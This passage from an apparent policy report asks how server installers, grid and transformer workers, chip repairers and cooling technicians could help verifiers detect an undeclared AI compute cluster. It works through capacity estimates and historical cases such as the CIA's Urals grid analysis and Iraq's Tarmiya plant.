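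A relabeller or export clerk at a server assembler might play a similar part for a hidden cluster. With one credible report that a particular consignment holds accelerators, investigators could use a forwarder's list of pallets and addresses to trace it, though only as far as the last recorded dock. The two governments also had the advantage of being able to seize the goods at sea, before they reached Libya, where they could not have stopped a truck.

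The inspectors also missed another container on the *BBC China*, which held centrifuge parts from a supplier in Turkey. It reached Libya in March 2004, and Libyan officials reported it themselves. An informant at one factory had no particular reason to know about another factory's container on the same ship.

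## What server installers can tell

Drivers usually see nothing of a hidden cluster past the loading dock. From there, installation crews wheel the racks into rows, connect the network cables and coolant hoses, and test the machines until the owner accepts them. Most work for contractors, but a few are field engineers sent by the server maker or network supplier to start up the equipment and trace faults. Installers spend weeks among the machines, so they can describe how many racks are in place and how the racks are connected.

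### From one rack to a whole hall

The rack model identifies the chip generation. An installer is unlikely to mistake an air-cooled H100 server, with its loud fans, for a liquid-cooled Blackwell rack. Blackwell and Vera Rubin racks are easier to confuse because both hold 72 accelerators. The figures used for the reference cluster put a Blackwell rack at 180 H100-equivalents and a Vera Rubin rack at about 637, so a verifier should ask early for a part number or a photograph of the label.

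A serial number can help trace a server to its maker and buyer. In November 2026, Bloomberg reporters found one for a Blackwell Ultra rack in loan documents, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. They ran it through a public warranty database and learned that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that a Chinese firm had offered the rack, in a Shanghai data center, as collateral for a $14 million loan. Gigabyte would not name the first buyer. Three days later it was checking whether it had shipped this rack to a Malaysian client in 2025, according to *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). An installer's photograph of a serial number could start the same search,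 but identifying the first buyer would still require the maker's sales records.

An installer can estimate the number of racks in a hall by multiplying the racks per row by the number of rows. Some of those racks hold network switches, storage or coolant pumps, so a count of 60 might mean only 50 racks of accelerators. Others may be empty. An unnamed official told Soeriaatmadja (2026), in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*, that police who searched a site of the cloud company Megaspeed in 2026 found racks that seemed not to have been unpacked, and no GPUs. It is therefore useful to ask installers whether the machines were running.

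Cable labels can help estimate the total number of rows, including those the installer never visited. Crews usually mark both ends of a cable with the row and rack it connects. Suppose a cabler remembers eight different row numbers, the highest of them 27. If the numbering starts at 1 and the eight are a random sample, the best estimate of the total is 27 + 27/8 − 1, or about 29 rows. Allied statisticians used the same formula to estimate German tank production from serial numbers. However, a cabler mostly handles labels from nearby rows, so the sample is not truly random and the total could be much higher.

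Spare space can be a sign of planned expansion. If a hall has 60 racks and another 40 positions with capped coolant pipes and unused power connections, the designer probably planned for 100. Bare floor is weaker evidence because the hall may not have enough power to fill it. A hall with power for 100 racks at 40 kW each can run only 33 Blackwell Ultra racks at 120 kW, so the other 67 positions may never be filled.

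### What the cables show

In a cluster for large training runs, each accelerator typically has its own high-speed link to a network that carries only traffic between accelerators. The accelerators exchange partial results constantly, and one slow link can hold up all the others. The links run from the racks to a first layer of switches. To keep full speed across the hall, the builder needs about the same number of links from the first layer to a second, and about the same number again from the second to a third layer that joins several halls.

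A hall of 60 Blackwell racks has 4,320 accelerators, so joining it to other halls at full speed would take about 4,320 links. With eight fibres per link, a common arrangement, that is 34,560 fibres, or 60 thick trunk cables of 576 fibres each. Builders often save money by installing fewer links between halls. The network on which Meta trained Llama 3 provided one-seventh of full speed between its largest blocks of accelerators, and at that ratio the hall would still need about nine trunks. If each hall served separate users, one or two trunks could carry the storage and outside traffic. A cabler who pulled the trunks would know how many there were without understanding what the network was for.

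Heavy cabling is good evidence that the machines can work as one system, but poor evidence that they do, since cloud companies also build such networks and rent out portions of them. Thin cabling doesn't rule out the machines working together, because developers can spread a training run over halls with slow links between them, with some loss of efficiency.

The best-informed person is probably the field engineer who tests the finished network. Before handover, engineers commonly run one calculation across all the linked accelerators and look for any that lag. To set up the test, they have to enter the number of accelerators involved. Unless the owner has each hall tested separately, one engineer could therefore know the exact size of a cluster that a hundred rack installers could only estimate.

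### Sixty racks in one of five halls

Suppose an installer fitted 60 racks in a hall with 40 more positions ready for use, and saw four similar halls from the outside. The table gives the capacity of the whole site, in H100-equivalents, under different assumptions about the rest of it.

| What the site holds | Racks | If Blackwell | If Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 racks in this hall, none in the others | 60 | 10,800 | 38,000 |
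| 60 in this hall, 30 in each of the others | 180 | 32,400 | 115,000 |
| 60 in every hall | 300 | 54,000 | 191,000 |
| 100 in every hall | 500 | 90,000 | 318,000 |

If the installer knows the racks are Blackwell, the natural estimate is 54,000, about half the reference cluster, with a range of 10,800 to 90,000. Most of that range comes from the assumption that the other four halls match this one, which changes the estimate by a factor of five. The spare positions change it by a factor of 1.7. Misremembering the number of racks, say as anywhere from 50 to 70, changes it by a factor of 1.4, and mistaking network cabinets for accelerator racks changes it by a factor of 1.2.

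These errors multiply, so the right comparison is between the squares of their logarithms. If the errors are independent, uncertainty about the other halls accounts for about 86% of the total. If the rack model is also unknown, that share falls to 56%, and the chip generation accounts for 35%. A verifier would learn more by finding someone who worked in another hall, or by asking how many trunk cables left this hall and where they went. Pressing this installer for a more exact count of the 60 would add little.

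### What a hall looks like from inside

Most installers could not name the operator with any confidence. Their contract may be with a cabling firm, which works for an integrator, which works for a landlord who rents out space. The company on the visitor badge may be any of these. Installers also cannot tell what the machines will be used for. They run standard test software and leave before the real work begins, and the same racks can train a model, answer users' questions or run weather forecasts.

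Installers would find it even harder to tell whether a site is declared, because the register is kept elsewhere. A state would probably build declared and undeclared halls from the same suppliers' standard designs, with the same locked doors and phone bans, since commercial data centers have those too. An installer who had worked in ten declared halls might notice nothing odd about an undeclared one.

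An installer knows the site's address unless the employer took care to hide it, and a verifier can check that address against the register. An agreement could also require a numbered seal or plaque at every declared site, and installers could learn to expect one. A state could forge the plaque, but if someone reported its number, the verifier would find that it belonged to another building or to none.

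### Data centers taken apart after inspection

*DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model*, a December 2025 article in the news outlet The Information, reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips. The article cited six people with knowledge of the matter, who described buyers who sent servers to data centers in countries where the chips were legal, then dismantled the servers and imported the pieces into China.

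Two later articles describe the installers' work. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training* says that Nvidia or its partners installed and tested the servers in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries 'far-fetched' reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* says that server makers sent contractors to inspect the finished installation, and that smugglers then took it apart rack by rack and carried servers over the border in suitcases. Both say that the smugglers preferred eight-chip servers to whole racks, which are harder to move. The Shanghai serial number suggests that at least one whole rack was smuggled anyway.

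Nvidia told Tom's Hardware that it had seen nothing to substantiate such "phantom datacenters" and had received no tips about them. It called the idea far-fetched but said it pursued any tip. The report rests on anonymous sources, and no court has tested its claims. Several thousand Blackwell chips would be on the order of 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the reference cluster.

If the account is right, the contractors who inspected the servers had nothing to report, because they saw real machines at a permitted address. Their description was accurate until the dismantling began. A different crew would have reassembled the servers in China, possibly without knowing about the earlier site. A verifier who interviewed only the contractors would therefore place the cluster in the wrong country. To detect the move, the verifier would have to return to the site unannounced or have the chips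 transmit their location. The Decoder cites a Reuters report that Nvidia was developing such a feature.

The six sources evidently knew about both ends of the operation, but nothing published identifies any of them as an installer. They could as easily have been brokers or DeepSeek staff. They spoke to reporters, and if Nvidia's statement is accurate, nobody had warned the company.

Taiwanese prosecutors describe a simpler deception in the case of the 130 Supermicro servers. False documents stated that the servers would go into a rented facility in Taiwan (Taipei Times, 2026). Prosecutors say an Nvidia manager and a Supermicro employee staged the required on-site inspection by taking "unsuspecting" colleagues to a data center (The Next Web, 2026). Those charged include a project manager at Chief Telecom, which rents out server space (Focus Taiwan, 2026). Someone in that job would normally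 know which customer's machines were due to arrive and when.

Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder's arrest*, reports that the defendants in the American Supermicro case allegedly organised a team in Southeast Asia to set up dummy servers, and arranged the team's meals and vans. Gerut mentions no tip from the team.

### The repair trade

Accelerators that run day and night fail, and Nvidia cannot legally service restricted ones in China, so local firms repair them. *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a July Reuters article that BNN Bloomberg ran, cites two repair firms in Shenzhen that said around a dozen companies offered the service, mostly for H100s and A100s. One of the two repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, at $1,400 to $2,800 each, and had a test room that held 256 servers and imitated its customers' data centers. The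 other could repair up to 200 a month.

Those volumes allow a rough estimate of the number of chips in use. The reporters' industry sources said a GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, so 20% to 50% would need repair each year. At full capacity the two firms could do 8,400 repairs a year, enough to serve 17,000 to 42,000 chips in use. That is a small part of the hundreds of thousands that smugglers are thought to have moved. The estimate is rough because the repair volumes are maximums and some owners replace broken chips instead of repairing them.

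If it used H100s, the reference cluster would need 1,700 to 4,200 repairs a month at the same failure rates. Meta's Llama 3 training run points to a lower rate of about 9% a year, or 750 repairs a month for 100,000 chips. Even that is more than the two firms could manage together. A state would have to spread the work over several workshops, keep a large stock of spares or train its own repairers. A verifier might hear about a customer who suddenly sent in hundreds of boards.

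A repairer knows the chip model, the fault and who sent the board. A batch of 50 boards shows that a customer has at least 50 accelerators, but a workshop that receives them by courier may never learn which building they came from or how many others are there. Like the chip resellers, the repairers had a legal trade to promote and talked to reporters, and one firm advertised its test room on social media. They still refused to be named because they feared attention from either government, and workshops that served a secret state project would have much more to fear.

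The workshops' orders suggest that restricted products can be used without approved support, although Nvidia told Reuters that this was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". A state could probably keep a hidden cluster running without the maker's field engineers, who are the installers a foreign verifier could most easily interview.

### Ready-built racks and in-house crews

H100 servers usually arrive individually, and a crew lifts each one into a rack and cables it. A Blackwell rack can come from the factory with the copper links between its accelerators already installed. The crew rolls it into position and connects power, coolant and the outside network.

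To estimate the effect on headcount, suppose two people install ten H100 servers a day, four people place six ready-built racks a day, and one person connects and checks 100 network links a day. Each accelerator needs three links, one for each layer of the network.

| Reference cluster | H100 | Blackwell | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placing servers or racks (person-days) | 2,500 | 370 | 105 |
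| Connecting network links (person-days) | 3,000 | 1,200 | 340 |
| Crew needed to finish in 40 working days | 140 | 40 | 11 |

The rates are guesses and leave out testing and coolant work, so real crews would be larger. Still, the earlier figure of 100 to 300 people for the installation stage fits separate servers better than ready-built racks. With the newest racks, one or two dozen trusted employees might be enough.

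The state could then use the operator's own staff instead of contractors, and keep them on to run the machines. That would remove the people who finish a job, move to another employer and talk about the last one. Workers at the rack factory could still report the model and number of racks, but not how cables joined them in the hall.

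## What electricity and power-equipment workers can tell

A state that installs the racks with its own staff still has to bring in power for them. Even the Vera Rubin version of the reference cluster needs 43 to 59 MW, about as much as 40,000 American homes use on average. Few buildings have a connection that large, so people usually have to apply for one, design it and build it, often before the walls go up. They learn how many megawatts the site will need, and most of them learn its address.

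### From application to meter

Connecting a large electricity user to the grid, called interconnection, begins with a load request. The customer gives the utility an address, a maximum demand and the date it needs power. Planning engineers add that demand to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, including when another one fails. If the grid can't carry the load, they specify new lines and a new substation, the fenced yard where transformers lower the voltage to a level the building can use.

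Designers then decide how many transformers the substation needs, including spares, and a buyer orders them from a factory. Line crews put up towers or bury cables. Before the power is first switched on, which is called energising, protection engineers set the relays that cut the power in a fault. To set them, the engineers need to know the largest current the site will normally draw. Once the site is energised, a meter records its consumption, typically every 15 or 30 minutes.

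| Stage | Who learns | What they learn about size | What they learn about location | Time before full operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load request | Account managers | Maximum demand requested | Exact address | 3–4 years |
| Grid study | Planning engineers | Demand and how fast it will grow | Exact address | 2.5–3.5 years |
| Substation design | Electrical designers | Transformer ratings and spares | Exact plot | 2–3 years |
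| Transformer order | Factory sales and test staff | Rating of each unit | Often only the buyer's name | 2–3 years |
| Line work | Surveyors, line and cable crews | Voltage and conductor size | Route and end point | 6–18 months |
| Energising | Protection and control-room engineers | Largest expected current | Exact site | 3–9 months |
| Metering | Meter technicians, billing clerks, grid dispatchers | Actual consumption | Exact site | From energising onward |

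The timings are rough judgements that assume American waiting times for equipment. A ministry could order a state-owned utility to skip the queue, but an engineer would still have to run the grid study or risk a blackout.

A developer's initial power request is the earliest figure and the least reliable. American developers often request more power than they end up using, and some file the same project with several utilities before choosing a site. An account manager who remembers a 200 MW request may be describing a project that was never built. A dispatcher who monitors the finished site's load has much better information about how much power it uses.

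### How early a transformer order comes

Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* put the average American wait in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks for a power transformer and 44 weeks for switchgear, the equipment that routes power and isolates faults. In July 2026, The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* reported waits of three to five years for the biggest transformers and said some suppliers had sold nearly all their switchgear through 2028. Waits for parts can also delay a transformer. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports two-year waits for bushings, the insulated terminals that carry current into the transformer's tank.

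A wait of 128 weeks is almost two and a half years, so if the state ordered its transformers a year before the agreement, when it starts diverting chips in Plan A, they would arrive about 18 months after the agreement began. A factory would have the order on its books the whole time. To have power sooner, the state would have to order earlier, take transformers meant for another project or find a site that already has them. China has a large transformer industry and could tell a factory to fill this order first, which might cut the warning to a few months.

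The order is early but weak evidence. Grid companies routinely buy transformers of this size, and a state could place the order in a grid company's name. The boom in ordinary data centers makes one more order even less conspicuous. The equipment maker Hubbell reported that data centers' purchases of electrical equipment had risen 80% since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). According to a Johns Hopkins study, data centers could account for up to two-thirds of the coming gap between supply and demand (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

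Delivery is harder to disguise. Accelerators travel as ordinary boxed freight, but a 100 MVA transformer weighs on the order of 100 tonnes and moves slowly on a trailer with many axles, over roads and bridges that engineers have checked in advance. The heavy-haul driver knows the rating on the nameplate and where the transformer was delivered. If there is no factory, housing or listed data center nearby, a verifier has reason to investigate.

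### From transformer rating to chips

Transformers are rated in megavolt-amperes (MVA), the voltage multiplied by the current. Because voltage and current don't rise and fall exactly together, the useful power in megawatts is slightly lower. The ratio of megawatts to MVA is the power factor, about 0.95 for a large data center.

Suppose a substation electrician reports two 100 MVA transformers, one of them a spare. At a power factor of 0.95, one transformer can deliver 95 MW. With an overhead factor of 1.2, that supports an IT load of 95 / 1.2, or about 79 MW. The H100 version of the reference cluster uses 1.3 kW per accelerator, so 79 MW would run about 61,000 H100s. Blackwell racks use 0.72 kW per H100-equivalent, so the same load would run about 110,000 H100-equivalents.

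| Assumption about the two transformers | IT load | H100 servers | Blackwell racks (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is spare | 79 MW | 61,000 | 110,000 |
| Both count as load | 158 MW | 122,000 | 220,000 |
| One is spare, overhead factor is 1.3 | 73 MW | 56,000 | 101,000 |
| One is spare, site uses 70% of the other's rating | 55 MW | 43,000 | 77,000 |
| One is spare, witness read a 60 MVA rating | 48 MW | 37,000 | 66,000 |

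If a site has two transformers and one is a spare, counting both doubles the estimate of the site's power capacity. The mistake is easy to make because operators commonly run both at half load, so that either can take over at once, and an electrician would see two identical machines running. A more useful question is whether the site could keep running at full load with one of them off. A designer or protection engineer would know, but a labourer who poured the foundations probably wouldn't.

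The last row of the table reflects how large transformers are rated. The nameplate often lists several ratings, such as 60, 80 and 100 MVA, depending on how many of the transformer's fans and pumps are running. A witness who remembers only the first number would understate the site's capacity by 40%.

If the racks are Vera Rubin, 79 MW would support 160,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents, but a verifier would still need an installer to identify the racks.

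A billing clerk can avoid the problem of spares. If the site used 60,000 MWh in a 30-day month, its average demand was 60,000 / 720 = 83 MW, and its IT load was about 69 MW. That would power 53,000 H100s, or 96,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks. These estimates are low because servers rarely draw their rated maximum all month, and a half-filled hall would look like a small cluster. A verifier would therefore want both the billing data, to measure current use, and the transformer capacity, to see how far the site could grow.

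### Other users with a large, steady load

A cluster that runs day and night has a high, fairly flat demand, unlike an office block, whose demand falls in the evening. Many other sites, such as cryptocurrency mines, have the same pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures for 137 mines that it has identified, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The average is 75 MW, close to the 86 MW of the reference cluster's Blackwell version, and the largest draw up to 500 MW.

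Ordinary data centers can also cause false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate, with 70% confidence, that there are 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, though it probably misses many in China. Aluminium smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also run around the clock. A verifier can therefore use the size and shape of a load to list candidate sites, but the list may be long.

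Checking the list of large power users against the register removes declared data centers, whose demand is already accounted for. Electricians who have been inside the other sites can rule out some of them. They can recognize a smelter by its rows of rectifiers, which convert the supply to direct current, and the long lines of furnaces that use it. Cryptocurrency mines usually have no spare transformers or backup generators, and many shut down when electricity prices jump. These signs are weaker evidence, because a state rushing to build a hidden AI cluster might also leave out the backup equipment.

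Training can cause sharp swings in electricity demand, which drops when thousands of accelerators pause together to exchange results or save their work, and then returns. Meta reported swings of tens of megawatts while training Llama 3. A dispatcher might notice them, but batteries or software that keeps the chips busy with unneeded calculations can smooth them out.

A state could also hide a cluster's electricity use within that of an existing customer. A smelter that makes 200,000 tonnes of aluminium a year, at about 14 MWh per tonne, draws about 320 MW. Cutting production by 27% would free 86 MW, enough for the Blackwell version of the reference cluster. The utility would see the same customer with much the same bill. But the furnace crews could report that a quarter of the furnaces were cold, and the electricians could report running a new cable to the building next door.

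### Power made on site

On-site generation lets the state avoid the load request, the grid study and the meter. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes power monitoring fairly easy to evade at any scale. They add that policies encouraging data centers to bring their own power may make on-site generation look normal.

Generating power on site replaces the utility's staff with another set of workers. Supplying 86 MW with mobile gas turbines of 16 MW each would take six units, plus one or two spares. Engineers from the turbine maker usually start the machines up and return to overhaul them. At 35% efficiency, the turbines would burn around 560,000 cubic metres of gas a day, enough for more than 100,000 homes. A gas company would have to lay a pipe and meter the flow. Without a pipe, the site would need about 20 tankers of liquefied gas every day, and every driver would know the site's location.

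New turbines are also hard to get quickly. The Next Web reports that GE Vernova, one of the main makers, had a backlog of 100 GW in early 2026. An order for 100 MW would be a thousandth of that backlog and attract little notice, but it could take years to arrive. A state in a hurry would rent mobile units or take them from its own power companies.

xAI's Colossus site in Memphis ran partly on mobile turbines. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, counted 35 turbines from the air, with a combined rating of about 421 MW. xAI had applied for permits for 15. Anyone delivering or connecting the machines could have corrected the smaller number.

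The turbine count would have been a less accurate guide to the number of chips. With an overhead factor of 1.3 and 1.3 kW per accelerator, 421 MW of turbines could run about 250,000 H100s. xAI reported about 200,000 accelerators, and the site was also drawing some grid power. Some of the turbine capacity was evidently spare, so counting it all as load would overstate the number of chips, just as counting a spare transformer would.

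xAI installed turbines for Colossus 2, its next site in the city, across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how Epoch AI used Elon Musk's posts and images in which the turbines looked connected to conclude that 110,000 Blackwell chips were running. Those chips would need about 240 MW by the figures used for the reference cluster. A turbine fitter who knew the turbines' power output could have made a similar estimate without the posts, but might have reported the wrong state for the cluster. Epoch AI also used turbine permits for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio. A hidden cluster would have no public permits, so workers would have to supply that information.

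### The Urals grid in a magazine photograph

In the 1950s the CIA wanted to know how much enriched uranium the Soviet Union could make. An enrichment plant's output depends directly on its electricity use, so the agency tried to measure the power reaching the plants in the Urals. The Soviets classified information about the region's grid and restricted travel there. *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt's 1967 article for the agency's internal journal, describes how Charles Reeves, who had controlled power flows for the Boston Edison Company, worked out how much power the plants received.

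In August 1958 Reeves showed Lowenhaupt a photograph in *Ogonëk*, a popular Soviet magazine, of the control room in Sverdlovsk from which dispatchers ran the Urals grid. A diagram of power stations, lines and substations ran across the wall. Censors had taped over the names and meters, and the picture cut off part of the diagram. Reeves did not know which area the diagram covered, which direction was north or what the symbols meant. He could estimate the power passing through each substation if certain dots stood for transformers, but he would have to calculate it from the lines and generating stations if they stood for switches.

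Reeves began with a hydroelectric plant near Perm that had 24 small generators. He recognised its line connections from a Soviet trade journal. He then used published reports of new lines to trace connections from there to a substation at Sverdlovsk and on to two other power stations. The board seemed to show eight generators at one and five at the other, the same numbers a visiting British delegation had reported in 1957.

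He then checked the diagram against everything else he could find. He later estimated that he had used 103 references from Soviet newspapers and journals, four delegation reports, 11 reports from returned prisoners of war and about 25 local photographs. Camera balloons had photographed the cleared strips where lines crossed forests. According to a commemorative book, a new line "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured that distance along the railway and found it ended at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of a uranium enrichment plant. Another copy of the photograph, cropped slightly higher, showed a substation there.

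In April 1959 Reeves estimated the Verkh Neyvinsk plant's supply at 1,000 MW, give or take 15%. He put the plutonium site at Kyshtym at 150 MW, give or take 30%, and an unidentified complex near Nizhnyaya Tura at up to 100 MW. That July a U-2 spy plane photographed two of the three sites. Close study of the pictures showed that his Verkh Neyvinsk estimate was about 10% too high and confirmed that the disputed dots were switches.

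The case is good evidence that someone who understands grids can estimate a secret site's power use from fragments of information, but weaker evidence that they could find a site the size of the reference cluster. Reeves already knew or suspected where the three complexes were, and the largest used several times as much power as the cluster would. His 15% margin of error on 1,000 MW was 150 MW, nearly the entire demand of the cluster's H100 version. Kyshtym is the closest match in size, but clouds hid it from the U-2, so the flight could not check his estimate of its power use.

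The CIA's economists tried a different method, subtracting ordinary consumption from total generation in the Urals. A 1961 CIA study of satellite photographs put the capacity available there at about 6,500 MW. A 5% error in that total is 325 MW, so subtraction could easily miss a hidden cluster.

Analysts also could not tell from power data what the Nizhnyaya Tura complex was for. They used the U-2 photographs to identify it as a site for making and storing nuclear weapons. Reeves took eight months to estimate loads that a dispatcher in Sverdlovsk could have read from the taped-over meters.

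### The buried supply at Tarmiya

Iraq's secret uranium plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had a power supply about as large as the reference cluster would need. The plant used electromagnetic separation, a power-hungry process in which large magnets sort uranium atoms by weight. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, a 1992 account by Davis and Kay, two of the inspectors, describes a 175 MW substation on the site. It fed 132 transformers of 1 MW each in two buildings beside the main hall. The H100 version of the reference cluster would need 169 MW.

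Before the 1991 Gulf War, Western intelligence had a low-grade human report of a possible nuclear site at Tarmiya. According to Kay (1993), photo interpreters didn't believe the report because they could see no security fence, no anti-aircraft guns and no power lines going in. The site didn't need a fence because the army had closed off the surrounding area. Kay says the power lines were underground because someone had told the Iraqis that photo interpreters look for them.

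The accounts differ on the route. Kay gives a distance of 25 km, while Davis and Kay describe a 30 kV line from a major substation several kilometres away. Either route would have been a big job. Delivering 150 MW at 30 kV and a power factor of 0.95 takes about 3,000 amps, and a large buried circuit at that voltage carries perhaps 600, so the crew would have had to lay around five circuits side by side. A satellite could miss the circuits once they were buried, but the workers who laid them would have known roughly how much power they could carry and where they ended.

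Foreign electricians knew about the load too. *EMIS Procurement*, a 2003 case study by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a Yugoslav state company designed and built the site between 1986 and 1990, and that another Yugoslav firm, EMO-OHRID, supplied and installed the electrical equipment. Siemens of Germany was a major supplier. The Iraqis told the builders that the site would make heavy military equipment using machine tools that needed a lot of electricity. The builders lost access to each group of buildings after handing it over, so they never saw the separators.

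These contractors could have told a foreign government the site's location and approximate power supply years before any inspector arrived. They had little reason to, because they had heard an explanation for the one thing that might have seemed odd. A better-informed questioner could have asked why a workshop needed more than a hundred identical transformers.

The inspectors asked something like that when they reached the site in May 1991. Iraq now said that Tarmiya made transformers. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, recalls that the huge electrical load and the many identical distribution cabinets did not fit that claim. That July, the IAEA's *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l'Iraq* (1991) put the main building's supply at more than 100 MW and noted that the building lacked the metalworking and coil-winding equipment a transformer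 factory needs. The inspectors applied the same test at Tuwaitha, Iraq's declared nuclear research centre, where one laboratory building's 7.4 MW supply was far too big for its stated use.

The mismatch showed that the declaration was false, but it took more evidence to establish what the plant did. American veterans of the Manhattan Project's electromagnetic programme studied the first team's photographs. During that team's visit, a defector who said he had worked on the project as an electrical engineer left Iraq. Unlike the Yugoslav electricians, he could explain what the power was for, and Davis and Kay write that his testimony made the puzzle much easier to piece together.

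## What cooling and building workers can tell

Nearly all the electricity that enters a cluster turns into heat inside the servers. If the cooling plant can't remove that heat as fast as the servers produce it, they shut down within minutes. Cooling capacity is therefore a second measure of a site's power, and a different group of workers knows what that capacity is. A state can hide its power supply by burying the cables, as Iraq did at Tarmiya, or by burning gas on site, but it still has to remove the same amount of heat.

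### How the heat gets out

In a liquid-cooled rack, each chip sits under a cold plate, a hollow metal block with coolant running through it. Hoses carry the warm coolant to a manifold, a pipe with a connection for each server, and then to a coolant distribution unit. Pumps in this unit circulate the coolant, and a heat exchanger passes its heat to a separate water loop that runs through the building. Fan-cooled servers heat the air in the hall instead, and large air handlers pass that heat to the water loop.

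Outside, three kinds of machine can release the heat, and large sites often use more than one kind. A chiller works like a refrigerator and can make the water colder than the outdoor air. A dry cooler is a radiator with fans, which uses less electricity but can't cool the water below the air temperature. A cooling tower evaporates some of the water.

The size and number of a hall's cooling pipes are enough for a rough estimate of its heat output. Water that warms by ten degrees Celsius carries about 42 MW of heat for every cubic metre that passes per second. A pipe half a metre wide, with water moving at 2.5 metres a second, carries about half a cubic metre per second, or 20 MW. A welder who remembers four such pipes leaving a hall could therefore estimate its heat output at about 80 MW. Designers choose different speeds and temperatures, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two.

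### Forty-eight chillers

Suppose a pipefitter connecting chillers at an undeclared site counted 48 of them, read on each a rating of 1.8 MW of heat, and learned from the foreman that one in five was spare. The working chillers can remove 48 × 0.8 × 1.8, or about 69 MW. If nearly all the heat comes from the servers, the IT load is also about 69 MW, enough to run 53,000 H100s at 1.3 kW each, or 96,000 H100-equivalents in Blackwell racks at 0.72 kW each, which is almost the whole reference cluster.

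| Assumption about the 48 chillers | IT load | H100 servers | Blackwell racks (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in five is spare | 69 MW | 53,000 | 96,000 |
| None is spare | 86 MW | 66,000 | 120,000 |
| One in three is spare | 58 MW | 44,000 | 80,000 |
| One in five is spare, pumps and power supplies add 10% to the servers' heat | 63 MW | 48,000 | 87,000 |

Counting every spare among dozens of chillers raises the estimate of the cluster's size by a quarter, whereas counting the spare in a substation with two transformers doubles it. Reading the wrong number off a chiller's nameplate causes a larger error. A chiller that removes 1.8 MW of heat draws perhaps 0.5 MW of electricity, so a witness who gave the electrical rating would understate the cluster's size by a factor of more than three. Makers also give capacity in tons of refrigeration, about 3.5 kW each, so the same machine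 might be listed as a 512-ton chiller.

The choice of chip can change the estimate more than any of these factors. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a profile of a large data center in Inner Mongolia, estimates that the site's 170 MW of IT load supports only 81,000 H100-equivalents because it uses Huawei's Ascend chips. At that rate, the pipefitter's 69 MW would support about 33,000 H100-equivalents.

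### Counting fans from orbit

Epoch AI estimates the power of data centers in much the same way, from satellite pictures. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers identify the type of cooling machine, then count the units and the fans on each and measure the fans' diameter. They worked out how these features relate to cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of products. They then calculate:

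IT load = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT load × peak overhead factor

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. By default, the researchers set the peak overhead factor, which is the overhead factor at full capacity, at 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to almost exactly the same figure. A site's true cooling capacity could in principle be twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment, but Epoch AI's estimates fell between 77% and 118% of other reference values. It expects 80% of its estimates of IT load to be correct to within a factor of 1.4. The researchers tuned the model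 on some of the same reference data, so it may do worse on unfamiliar designs.

xAI's Colossus 2 was a useful check. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2*, by a research firm that sells data on the chip industry, counted 119 air-cooled chillers in August 2025 and put them at about 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counted 121 in September and also estimated 200 MW. A company filing later gave about 110,000 Blackwell chips and 210 MW, which Epoch AI takes to be the power of the servers alone. Adding the network and other computing equipment brings the IT load to 239 MW, so the chiller count was about 16% too low, unless xAI added more chillers before it switched on the cluster. These figures also imply 0.86 kW per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the pipefitter's 69 MW would support 80,000 in Blackwell racks instead of 96,000.

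If an analyst estimated 69 MW from a picture, the usual error of a factor of 1.4 would put the true figure anywhere from 49 to 97 MW. The pipefitter's nameplate reading removes most of that uncertainty.

Workers can also prevent larger mistakes. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, far too much for a building of its size, because its researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Any chiller technician on the site could have corrected them. The method doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators. It also wouldn't work for a site with coolers in a basement or pipes to a river, but the crew that installed that equipment could describe it.

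Equipment in a picture may also be idle. At the first Colossus site, Epoch AI found that xAI had disconnected or removed all the air-cooled chillers by February 2026, after building cooling towers. An analyst who counted all the cooling equipment standing during the changeover could have counted the same heat twice. To judge whether a building at Horinger is running, the researchers look for parked cars, coloured blurs from spinning fans and condensed vapour above the towers. A commissioning technician would know the day each chiller started and which halls it served.

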